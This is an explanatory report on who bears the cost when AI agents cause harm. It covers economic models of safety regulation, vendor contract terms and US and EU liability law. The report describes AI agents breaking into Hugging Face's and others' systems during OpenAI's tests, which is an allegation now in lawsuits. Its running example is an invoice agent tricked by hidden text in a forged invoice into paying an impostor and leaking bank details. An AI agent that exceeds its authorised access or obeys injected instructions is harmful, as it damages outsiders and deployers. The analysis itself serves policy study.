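The companies could not reach this result by promising each other to do more. Once the developer had brought safety to 0.3, the specialist would earn slightly more by stopping at 0.55 than by continuing to 0.6. The developer would expect this and hold back. A rule that binds both companies makes their promises credible, which might explain why some companies ask for regulation.

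Regulating both companies does not help if the developer's floor is too low. With floors of 0.1 for the developer and 0.45 for the specialist, the developer would do the minimum and final safety would still fall to 0.45. A floor for the developer alone never backfires in the model, because the developer cannot use it to shift work onto the specialist.

### How general the result is

Laufer and colleagues prove that in every one-attribute game with these cost functions, not just this example, some floor for the specialist lowers safety as long as both companies receive some of the revenue. They expect a nearly identical proof to work if costs rise with a higher power than the square.

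The range of harmful floors is wider when the developer keeps more of the revenue. With the same costs as before, a developer that keeps 20 percent will exploit floors between 0.45 and 0.5, while one that keeps 80 percent will exploit floors between about 0.3 and 0.5. This is a concern with AI agents because many vendors depend on a few developers with strong bargaining power.

Letting the companies renegotiate their revenue split after the regulator announces the rule reduces the damage but does not always prevent it. In one example, the specialist faces a floor of 0.49, and the companies maximise their combined profit by giving the developer about 88 percent of the revenue. The developer then does half of the safety work, and final safety falls only from 0.5 to 0.49. This split leaves the specialist with no profit, so a real specialist would probably want something in return.

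In a fuller version of the game, companies invest in performance as well as safety, and work on one may make the other cheaper or more expensive. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor for the specialist backfires if, for each company,

k < the smallest of √(p × s), p × rs / rp and s × rp / rs

where k measures how much performance and safety raise each other's cost, p and s are the company's cost coefficients for performance and safety, and rp and rs are the revenue from a unit of each. If all four of those coefficients equal 1, k has to be below 1. The condition ensures that both companies would invest in both qualities without regulation. It always holds if work on safety makes performance cheaper or has no effect on its cost.

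They also solved this version on a computer for 105,651 combinations of floors, with equal costs and an equal revenue split. Floors backfired when the specialist's was just below the unregulated safety level of 0.5 and the developer's was low or absent. Another 49,686 games covered 98 ways to split the revenue. Some floors backfired under each of three bargaining rules, which maximised the sum of the two companies' profits, the product of those profits or the smaller profit.

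The number of games depends on how finely the researchers searched and does not show how often real rules backfire. After the paper appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Laufer similarly wrote in Fast Company Middle East that the model "is not a measure of any existing law".

### Where the assumptions matter

The model assumes that customers pay more for a safer product. This is plausible for false payments, since the manufacturing firm would lose its own money, but less plausible for the supplier's bank details. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many potential harms fall on third parties.

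If safety earned no revenue, neither company would provide any without a rule, so a weak floor could not backfire by reducing it. Laufer and colleagues accept this. Their warning therefore applies least to harms that only outsiders suffer, which are the harms that most need regulation.

Ignoring harm to outsiders also makes the rules that profit both companies look better than they are. In the example, a safety level of 1 is best for the two companies combined. If each unit of safety also prevented 0.5 in harm to outsiders, the best level for everyone combined would be 1.5, so a standard that both companies welcome could still be too low.

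Real safeguards are less interchangeable than a single number for safety implies, so the specialist can't always make up for what the developer leaves out. Suppose the manufacturing firm relies on a hardened model, and payments go out without anyone approving them. A new rule requires approval, and the developer responds by no longer hardening the model. On the earlier figures, the firm's expected loss from false payments falls from 2,000 to 1,000 dollars a year. But the supplier's expected loss from leaked bank details, which approval does not prevent, doubles from 500 to 1,000 dollars.

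The specialist can also make a model less safe, a possibility the game leaves out. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that further training to improve a model's performance can weaken its safeguards, especially if its weights are public. A safety floor for the finished product would guard against this damage, but one for the developer's model would not. This is a good reason to keep some duties on vendors, even though duties on developers look safer in the game.

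Perfect enforcement is another generous assumption. If the developer does no safety work because it expects the specialist to meet the 0.45 floor, and the specialist then ignores the floor, final safety is only 0.25, half the level without any rule.

Enforcing a weak rule only occasionally can also do harm, and can be worse than enforcing it fully. If the developer expects the specialist to comply half the time, the developer's most profitable choice is to bring safety to 0.125, half its usual level. Final safety is then 0.45 if the specialist complies and 0.375 if it does not. In this example, the developer cuts back whenever it thinks the chance of compliance is above 40 percent.

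### A later model without backfiring

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a more reassuring result. In its model, one developer serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives legal advice it is not qualified to give, the agency bears the cost. Both the developer and the agencies can reduce such accidents by collecting more data for safety training. The developer's data helps every agency, while an agency's own data suits its task better but helps only that agency.

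A weak floor for the agencies has no effect here because they would have met it anyway. Each agency has a level of safety beyond which more data is not worth its cost, and it fills any gap between that level and what the developer provides. In the game by Laufer and colleagues, the specialist adds a fixed amount whatever the gap, so the developer needs a rule to make the specialist do its work.

The developer also gains less from skimping on safety in Tsoy's model. It negotiates its fee with each agency after doing its own safety work, and an agency that expects to spend more on safety pays less for the developer's model. Laufer and colleagues instead give the developer a share of revenue, without deducting any of the specialist's costs. Tsoy attributes their backfiring result to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining.

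Which model fits agents better depends partly on what deployers and vendors know. The manufacturing firm would check more payments if it learned that a new version of the AI model was easier to fool. If nobody told it, it would carry on as before, and the developer's cut in safety work would make the agent less safe. Better disclosure would therefore bring the market closer to Tsoy's more favourable case, though a small firm that pays a list price has little chance to negotiate a discount for a less safe model.

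Even in that case the developer may invest too little in safety. The agencies would together be willing to pay for more shared safety work, but each negotiates alone and the developer receives only part of the benefit it creates. The agencies tend to invest more than would maximise the industry's profit, because a safer agency has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals.

Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement and considers only fairly minor accidents that become rarer with more training data. The model excludes catastrophic risks, so it is of little use for analyzing agents that break into other companies' systems.

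A rule can also weaken investment by reducing the profits that pay for it. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) studies a developer and two competing firms that adapt its model, focusing on quality and consumers' gains rather than safety. If a policy makes the firms compete harder on price, each earns less from a better product and may spend less on improving it. In this analysis, such policies benefit consumers only when computing power or data preparation is relatively expensive. Policies that make the firms compete on quality always benefit consumers, although they reduce the firms' profits.

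All three models are theoretical, and none measures how companies responded to an actual rule. Europe's duties for vendors of high-risk agents, due to start in December 2027, may allow a test. Researchers could compare developers' safety work for the uses those duties cover with their work for other uses, before and after the start date. Spending alone would be a poor measure, because safety work may become cheaper. A better test would be to run the same attacks on successive AI models, without the vendors' safeguards, and see whether the models' resistance improves more slowly for uses where vendors have new duties.

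If a regulator does not know how much safety companies would provide voluntarily, it cannot tell whether a safety floor for vendors is weak enough to backfire. Adding a meaningful floor for developers reduces that danger. In both safety models, a floor for the developer alone never lowers final safety as long as the companies stay in the market. But if that floor is too strict, the developer may withdraw, and vendors and deployers would lose access to its AI model.

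## How contracts divide losses between vendors and customers

Regulators have set few minimum standards for agents, so the contract between vendor and customer usually determines who bears the loss when an agent loses money. Standard contracts leave almost all of the loss with the customer, using clauses that software companies relied on long before AI agents existed. According to Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI*, an article for British businesses, many agent contracts are ordinary software contracts with a few AI terms added.

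### The clauses that move a loss

A warranty is a promise about the product, for example that an agent will read 99 percent of invoices correctly. If the vendor breaks that promise, the customer can claim damages. A disclaimer removes promises that the law would otherwise add to the contract, so the customer takes the agent "as is". Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, dated June 2025 according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, disclaim any promise that the model's outputs are accurate or free of errors.

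Contracts usually also make the customer responsible for checking outputs. Under Anthropic's terms, the customer must judge whether outputs suit its purpose and where a person should review them. If a false payment leads to a dispute, a vendor with such a clause can argue that the customer should have had someone review the payment.

If the customer proves a breach, a cap limits the damages. Anthropic's terms set the cap at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and it applies even if Anthropic was negligent. They also exclude lost profits, lost data and other indirect losses.

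An indemnity, a contractual promise to cover another party's losses or legal costs, mostly matters when an outsider sues. Anthropic defends paying customers against claims that its models or their outputs infringe intellectual property, such as copyright. Customers defend Anthropic against claims related to the data they put into the model or to uses Anthropic forbids. Neither side has to defend the other to the extent that the claim arises from the other's fraud, wilful misconduct, breach of contract or violation of the law. The cap, which otherwise limits what a customer can recover to at most a year's fees, does not apply to indemnities, so a customer may owe Anthropic an unlimited amount.

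### Three developers' terms

Anthropic applies the same commercial terms when businesses use its agent products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, so the terms are both a developer's and a vendor's. The table compares them with OpenAI's *Business Terms* from November 2023 and Meta's 2026 terms, as described in National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*.

| Clause | Anthropic (2025) | OpenAI (2023, since replaced) | Meta (2026) |
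|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | None; "as is" | The service matches its documentation; otherwise "as is" | None; "as is" |
| Responsibility for outputs | Customer evaluates them and decides where a person should review them | Customer is solely responsible for using and evaluating them | Customer is solely responsible and assumes all risks |
| Limit on damages | No indirect losses; 12 months' fees for the rest | The same, with exceptions such as gross negligence | No lost profits or indirect losses |
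| Claims for which the customer indemnifies the developer | Those related to its data or to forbidden uses | Those related to its data, its applications or its breaches of the terms | Those arising from its use of Meta's Business Agents |

OpenAI has since replaced its 2023 terms with a *Services Agreement*. When ConductAtlas (2026) recorded the agreement in May, OpenAI had last updated it in December 2025. It keeps the 12-month cap, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, though this summary is machine-written. The older indemnity was especially burdensome for agent vendors because an agent built on OpenAI's model would have counted as the vendor's "application". The vendor might therefore have had to defend OpenAI even if the model had caused the failure.

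Developers can improve their standard terms, as they did by adding indemnities for intellectual property claims. Microsoft, Adobe, Google, OpenAI and others introduced these in quick succession, and they had become standard for paying customers by early 2024, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. The indemnities may protect customers less well when they use agents than when they use chatbots, because most agents combine a model with other companies' tools, and Anthropic excludes claims that arise from combining its service with other companies' technology. They also don't cover a firm's losses when its agent pays the wrong account.

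### "Solely responsible"

The law firm Dickinson Wright warned in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) that one of the biggest builders of agents was making its business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The company is almost certainly Meta. The phrase appears in Meta's updated Commercial Terms, which took effect on 30 October 2026, ten days before the article was published.

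Meta warns in its terms that its AI features may make mistakes and may produce unsuitable results. The customer assumes "any and all risks" of those features and the resulting content, including losses not caused by a mistake. The terms bind anyone who uses Meta's products commercially, even a shop with a Facebook page, and continued use counts as acceptance.

The indemnity is in a separate document, Meta's Business AI Terms. National Law Review gives the example of a Business Agent that answers a shop's customers on WhatsApp and misstates the shop's refund policy. The shop could face a claim from the buyer and also have to pay for Meta's defence. Whether Meta could enforce the indemnity would depend on the claim and the applicable law.

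OpenAI's 2023 terms already made customers solely responsible for how they used outputs. Anthropic's terms do not use the phrase "solely responsible", but their disclaimer and their requirement that customers check outputs leave customers in much the same position. Meta's terms are harsher, mainly because they combine this responsibility with a broad indemnity. But a contract binds only its parties, so Meta's customers cannot sign away the rights of anyone else an agent harms.

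### Anthropic's usage policy of November 2026

Developers can also use contracts to require safeguards. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026). Its rules for high-risk uses matter more to deployers than its new ban on needless cruelty to the company's models, which was the focus of press coverage.

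These rules cover recommendations about individuals in 11 areas, including medicine, credit, insurance, housing and employment. A qualified person must meaningfully review each recommendation before anyone delivers it as advice or acts on it. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation, the training or experience to evaluate it, and any licence the law requires. The reviewer remains responsible for the result. The customer must also tell the person affected that it used AI. Where the law allows, the customer can skip the review for certain wholly favourable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim in full.

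The policy has separate rules for hardware that acts on the model's output without a person's approval and could injure someone, such as a factory press, a delivery robot or a drug pump. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic. The equipment or a separate controller must enforce any limits on speed, force or dose, whatever the model produces. This last requirement is probably the most valuable, because it works even if an attacker has fooled the model and the operator is slow to react.

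These rules do not cover the invoice agent because they exclude business operations that do not involve advice or decisions about a specific individual. But if the manufacturing firm used the agent to screen job applicants, the firm would need a qualified reviewer. In 2025 Anthropic had limited its high-risk requirements to outputs that consumers see, according to its *Usage Policy Update*. The new wording has no such limit, so it covers a recruitment tool that only the firm's staff see. It applies more than a year before Europe's high-risk rules for hiring do.

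When customers break the policy, Anthropic can warn them, slow their access or cut it off. But it can't easily find out whether a recruiter read an agent's reasons before rejecting an applicant.

The policy also shifts losses to customers. If a customer skips a required review and a rejected applicant sues Anthropic over it, the customer must defend Anthropic and pay any judgment, without a cap. Vendors are also exposed to their own customers' conduct, because the policy covers the people who use a vendor's product. Marks & Clerk advise businesses that build on Claude to check whether their terms of use cover this risk. Vendors will probably copy Anthropic's requirements into their contracts and ask deployers for a matching indemnity.

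### The forged invoice under standard terms

Suppose the manufacturing firm pays its vendor $24,000 a year for the invoice agent, under terms like Anthropic's. The agent has sent $200,000 to an impostor, and the firm wants the vendor to repay it.

The vendor can argue that it never promised an agent that would resist hidden text, and that the firm should have reviewed large payments. If the arbitrator agrees, the firm gets nothing. Otherwise, the firm has to prove that a breach by the vendor caused the payment. Mondaq considers this difficult, partly because an AI system may not behave the same way twice. Even if the firm proves this, the cap limits its recovery to $24,000, or 12 percent of its loss. The vendor might also argue that the stolen money is an indirect loss, for which it owes nothing.

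The amount the firm can expect to recover is

expected recovery = q × min(L, C) − legal costs

where q is its chance of winning, L is the loss, C is the cap and min means the smaller of the two. With a one-in-four chance of winning, the firm can expect 6,000 dollars before legal costs. An arbitration could easily cost more than that, so the firm might sensibly not bring a claim.

A customer could try to get around the liability cap by alleging gross negligence. In *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026), Mayer Brown expects customers to make this argument, for instance after an agent told to buy ten chairs buys one chair a thousand times. OpenAI's 2023 terms lifted the cap for gross negligence. Anthropic's terms contain no such exception, though they limit liability only as far as the law permits.

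The firm has no contract with the model developer, and its bank may not cover the loss either. Since 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo has treated an AI agent's instructions as the customer's own, even when the agent exceeds its authority, according to Realtid's *Bankerna*. JPMorgan Chase and Citi have made similar changes. These terms are for online banking, and a company's account may have different ones, but the changes suggest that banks do not want to bear this risk.

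If the forged invoice copied a genuine order, the supplier can still demand payment under its sales contract, so the firm pays twice. The supplier would have to rely on liability law to claim for the leak of its bank details, but the vendor's and the developer's caps would not limit that claim.

If the supplier sued the developer, the manufacturing firm might end up bearing the cost. The forged invoice was data that the vendor's product had put into the model, so the developer could ask the vendor to take over its defence, and the vendor could then ask the same of the firm. The developer would lose this protection to the extent that the claim arose from its own violation of the law, and the parties would probably argue about whether carelessness counts as a violation. In the worst case, the firm would recover nothing for its own loss and would also pay for the supplier's.

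### Whether the deployer should bear the loss

A good argument for leaving much of the loss with the deployer is that it chooses the agent's task, permissions and supervision. In the earlier figures, having an employee approve large payments costs the firm 1,000 dollars a year and prevents 3,000 dollars of expected losses. If the vendor repaid every false payment in full, the firm would have no financial reason to pay for that check.

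Full compensation would also raise prices for everyone. On the same figures, covering each customer would cost the vendor 4,000 dollars a year, a sixth of its fee. Covering a customer that approved payments would cost only 1,000 dollars. Unless the vendor could identify these customers, they would pay more to cover the losses of those that didn't approve payments. The vendor may also not know whether an agent will have access to an account holding 5,000 dollars or 5 million.

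The argument is weaker for failures that the deployer cannot prevent. National Law Review points out that the customer bears the consequences of the model's behavior but has the least insight into it. Customers also often have no say in the terms. Meta advises businesses that disagree with its terms to stop using its products commercially, and Anthropic can change its standard terms with 30 days' notice, though not retroactively.

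A low cap also weakens the vendor's reasons to make its agent safer. Suppose the vendor could cut the chance of a false payment from 2 to 1 percent a year. This would save the firm 2,000 dollars a year on average, but the vendor would save only 60 dollars because it expects to pay 6,000 dollars per incident. Liability alone would give the vendor reason to buy a safeguard that cost 50 dollars per customer, but not one that cost 100. Customers might pay more for a safer agent, but only if they could tell that it was safer.

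A clause that makes the customer responsible for checking an agent's work suits an agent that regularly hands its work back to a person. It is harder to defend when the vendor advertises an agent that needs no supervision. Mondaq finds it unclear how courts would treat such a clause, because they are reluctant to read a contract in a way that leaves one party's main obligation meaningless. *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers* (Hill, 2026) reports a New York state enforcement attorney's warning that terms of service might not fully shield the makers of an agent that mishandles users' money.

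### Negotiated contracts

Large customers can negotiate, but they rarely publish their contracts, so there is more evidence about what lawyers advise than about what customers obtain. A few special terms are public. OpenAI's *Service Terms* extend its indemnity for enterprise customers to claims about their use or distribution of outputs. Anthropic may adapt its use restrictions for some government customers if it judges the contract's limits and safeguards adequate. Neither provision requires the developer to pay for an agent's mistaken actions.

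Mondaq advises customers to test an agent against agreed criteria before committing to it, and to ask for approval checkpoints, a right to end the contract without giving a reason, and cover for claims by third parties. Customers can also ask for a liability cap above the usual 100 percent of annual fees and a warranty based on measurable behaviour, but vendors usually refuse to guarantee accuracy. According to an opinion piece in Observer, large buyers will require records of what an agent did, which would also make it easier to prove a breach.

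A higher cap helps only if the customer can show that the vendor broke a promise. Suppose the manufacturing firm negotiated a cap of five times its annual fees, or 120,000 dollars. With a one-in-four chance of winning, its expected recovery before legal costs would rise from 6,000 to 30,000 dollars. Now suppose it kept the old cap but obtained a warranty that the agent would pay only accounts an employee had entered. If that raised its chance of winning to three in four, it could expect 18,000 dollars. With both the higher cap and the warranty, it could expect 90,000 dollars, still less than half of what it lost.

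## How liability law divides harm to outsiders

The caps and disclaimers in those contracts do not bind the supplier, which loses 50,000 dollars in the earlier example because the invoice agent leaked its bank details. Dickinson Wright points out that no federal statute in the United States deals with liability for AI agents, so the supplier has to rely on general law to recover anything from the deployer, the vendor or the developer. It could try negligence, product liability, liability for someone else's acts, or computer-crime law.

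### Negligence

A negligence claim generally requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) lists these elements in an account of a Congressional Internet Caucus discussion about rogue agents.

The Learned Hand test roughly indicates which precautions are reasonable. On the earlier figures, hardening the model costs 50 dollars a year per deployer and prevents 500 dollars of the supplier's expected losses, so a developer that left it out would fail the test. The deployer's missing approval step is irrelevant to the leak, so the supplier would do better to argue that the deployer should have prevented its agent from sending bank details to unknown addresses. A filter that cost 200 dollars a year and stopped nine leaks in ten would prevent 900 dollars of expected losses.

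According to a second Mondaq article on agentic AI, the standard of reasonable care is also likely to develop quickly as industry practices mature. Supervising an agent loosely may seem acceptable today but could later count as careless.

The kind of loss is probably a bigger obstacle for the supplier. Many American courts do not award damages for negligence when a stranger's carelessness has cost the claimant only money, with no injury or property damage. This rule prevents one careless act from making a company liable to an almost unlimited number of people. The exceptions vary by state, and courts have disagreed about how the rule applies to leaked data. Since agents that handle payments and paperwork mostly cause financial losses, the rule may protect their makers more than any argument about AI. The supplier has a simpler claim against the deployer if their sales contract requires the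 deployer to keep bank details confidential.

The best-known decision on a careless statement by an AI system is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the case. In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a reduced fare up to 90 days after travelling. The airline then refused his claim because its rules required passengers to apply before the trip. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ruled for Moffatt and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own mistakes.

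The Moffatt decision is good evidence that a deployer cannot blame its software for incorrect information given to customers. It gives weaker support to the supplier. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. Moffatt was also a customer who had relied on the airline's own website.

### Product liability

Under strict product liability, a claimant harmed by a defective product does not have to prove that the maker was careless. The supplier could argue that the agent's design was defective because it treated text in an invoice as an instruction, or that the vendor failed to warn deployers about this weakness. In a design case, according to Mondaq, courts will probably ask whether a safer alternative was feasible. The hardened model would be such an alternative. A design claim is less strict than the term "strict liability" suggests, because the court asks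 much the same question as in a negligence case.

American courts have usually treated software as a service rather than a product, as Haykel notes, which would rule out a product liability claim. But in 2025 a federal court in Florida let such claims proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app over her son's suicide. The court treated the app as a product to the extent that she complained about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

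Whether AI software counts as a product remains unsettled. In October 2026 OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three lawsuits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product (Field 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The reasoning in *Garcia* might suit agents better than chatbots, because a claimant can more easily separate an agent's actions from the expression of ideas. But product liability also mainly compensates injury and property damage, so the supplier may again be unable to recover its purely financial loss.

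Lawsuits over partly self-driving cars give some idea of how juries might divide responsibility between a maker and an inattentive user. Haykel reports that Tesla and Uber escaped liability in most such cases until August 2025, when a jury found Tesla partly liable for a death involving its Autopilot system.

### Answering for someone else's acts

An employer normally has to pay for harm that employees negligently cause in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. If the same rule applied to AI agents, the supplier could claim from the manufacturing firm without having to identify a safeguard the firm had missed. However, the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, requires the agent to consent to act, and software can't consent. According to Dickinson Wright, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program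 as an instrument of the person using it.

Treating an AI agent as a tool stops the firm that uses it from saying that the agent acted on its own account. This matters most for contracts, because an order the agent places will probably bind the firm even if no employee saw it. It helps outsiders less with accidents, because people who use tools normally pay for accidental harm only if they were careless. The firm might therefore have to pay if an employee carelessly leaked bank details, but not if a well-supervised agent leaked them.

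A company can still be another company's agent in the legal sense. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that screening tools sold by the software company Workday discriminated against him. A federal court in California let the claim proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers who used its tools. The court has not found that Workday discriminated. The ruling is important because it lets an outsider sue the vendor directly, but it depends on employment laws that cover employers' agents as well as employers, and the supplier has no comparable law to rely on.

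### Computer-crime law and intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, allows victims to sue. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a claimant must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or exceeded its authorisation, obtained information, and caused losses of at least 5,000 dollars within a year.

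The supplier cannot meet these conditions because the invoice agent did not break into anything. It read an email sent to the firm and copied details from the firm's own records. An outsider whose systems an agent did enter, such as Hugging Face, would still have to prove intent. Hacking laws are designed for people who mean to break in, but a company may not know that its agent is doing so. At a hearing in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the first major appeal on the subject, a judge asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to a report on Stockopedia.

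Perplexity sells a browser with an agent that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon objected that the agent did not identify itself and broke the site's terms. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of users' Amazon accounts, even if the users had consented. On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, cancelled that order. It held that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers, because the user had accessed them with Perplexity's help.

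The judges relied on how the agent communicates. It takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for using the site. Only the user's computer contacts Amazon. McCarthy (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the court called the agent "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court reached the same result under California's hacking law. In September it left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

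The preliminary ruling addresses only Amazon's chances of winning under the two hacking laws, and leaves open claims for breach of contract or negligence. Cooley warns that the result might differ if a vendor contacted websites from its own servers or controlled the agent more closely. A vendor could therefore reduce its legal risk by routing traffic through customers' computers, although this would not make the agent safer. It might also expose customers to lawsuits. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users instead.

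### The lawsuits against OpenAI

No court has yet decided whether OpenAI is liable for what its agents did to Hugging Face and others. OpenAI disputes the allegations in the main lawsuits.

| Who is suing | Filed | Legal basis | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's attorney general | 1 June 2026 | Negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and deceptive practices, among others | Damages, penalties and court orders |
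| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit | 29 September 2026 | California's hacking and unfair competition laws | An order to keep OpenAI's technology out of other people's systems |
| California's attorney general | 16 November 2026 | Public nuisance and unfair competition | Court-ordered changes at OpenAI |

None of these plaintiffs is a company that OpenAI's agents broke into. Hugging Face indicated that it would not sue, and Nvidia has since agreed to buy it, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). Courts may therefore never hear the case that would best test whether such a victim can recover its losses.

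California's unfair competition law lets private plaintiffs sue only if they lost money or property because of the conduct they complain about. LASST, the nonprofit suing OpenAI, does not claim that OpenAI's agents hacked it, but it will still have to show such a loss. It also has to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes how LASST uses a new state law, AB 316, which bars the defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. But OpenAI could raise a different defence, that it did not know about the break-in. The warnings its staff received from late May onwards may matter a great deal to that defence.

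The *Perplexity* ruling probably helps OpenAI less than it might seem. Perplexity's agent was a tool that customers used, but OpenAI was running its own agents, so if an agent is a tool, OpenAI was the user.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is suing OpenAI for public nuisance rather than under the hacking laws. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with the public's safety or comfort, and the state does not have to show that OpenAI intended a break-in. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's office alleges that OpenAI created such a nuisance by failing to secure and monitor its tests. The state's complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*. If a court agreed, its finding would also help future negligence claimants, because companies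 generally have to guard only against harm they could foresee.

Florida's case against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, originally concerned ChatGPT's effects on its users, including children (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). In September, a federal judge sent the case back to a state court without deciding who was right (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). Two weeks later, Florida cited the Hugging Face attack in asking the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval (WLRN, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026). Such an order would prevent future harm to outsiders but would not compensate past victims.

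### New statutes and bills

Legislators have responded to these uncertainties with measures that burden different companies.

| Measure | Status | Developers and vendors | Deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously | The same |
| AI LEAD Act | Bill in the US Congress | Liable for defective design, failure to warn and broken express promises | Liable as developers if they substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse it |
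| AI Agent Accountability Act | Bill in the US Congress | Liable for omitting reasonable safeguards if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack | Liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage |
| EU's revised Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Liable for defective software without proof of fault | Liable as manufacturers if they substantially modify a product |

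AB 316 removes one defense but creates no new claim, so the supplier would still have to prove negligence or a defect. Each company could still argue that it did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or was less to blame than somebody else.

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act in September 2025. It would settle whether AI systems are products by defining them as products. According to a summary by its sponsors on the Senate Judiciary Committee, it would also override some of the contract terms described earlier, by preventing developers and deployers from enforcing a clause that unreasonably limits liability for harm caused by an AI system. It is less clear whether this would affect an indemnity, which leaves the developer liable to the victim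 but makes a customer cover the cost.

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to the technology news site MeriTalk, it would apply parts of the CFAA to companies that run agents and add criminal and civil liability for developers. It would narrow the gap over intent, because a developer could be liable for poor safeguards even if it had not intended a break-in. It would not help the supplier, whose bank details leaked without any hacking by the agent. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

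Europe's directive takes effect sooner, as EU countries have to write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers the makers of components as well as finished products. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one, and the company then has to disprove it. But only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. The directive excludes purely financial losses and property used only for business. It would therefore cover a pedestrian's injury by a delivery robot but not the supplier's loss.

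A separate AI Liability Directive might have helped the supplier more. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to make fault easier to prove under national law, partly by letting courts presume a causal link between a company's fault and what its AI system did. It would not have been limited to the types of damage in the product directive. The EU never adopted it (Tran 2026, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*), and the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In Europe the supplier therefore depends on each country's ordinary rules on fault.

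### Strict liability or negligence

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Both strict liability and negligence can lead a company to take worthwhile precautions, but they can lead to different decisions about whether to use an agent at all. Suppose an invoice agent saves the manufacturing firm 300 dollars a year compared with a clerk, but causes outsiders an average of 400 dollars of harm a year even after its companies have taken every worthwhile precaution. Under negligence, the companies owe nothing for that remaining harm, so the firm uses the agent, and the firm and the outsiders together are 100 dollars a year worse off. Under strict liability, the companies must pay for the harm, which is more than the agent saves, so the firm keeps the clerk. If the agent saved 3,000 dollars a year, the firm would use it under either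 rule.

Strict liability also spares the victim from identifying the missing precaution, which helps considerably with AI because the developer and the vendor hold most of the evidence. Tran argues that claimants are in a weaker position under existing law because AI systems are opaque and many companies are involved. Even under strict liability, the victim has to prove that the agent caused the harm.

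Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). He also thought that existing state law could hold companies to account, and warned that the need to prove intent could limit criminal law. Hawley, who chaired the hearing, wants companies to answer for agents they make "in a reckless kind of way". Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so it is harder to prove than negligence. His new bill would therefore hold companies that run agents to a lower standard than ordinary negligence law does, though with criminal penalties.

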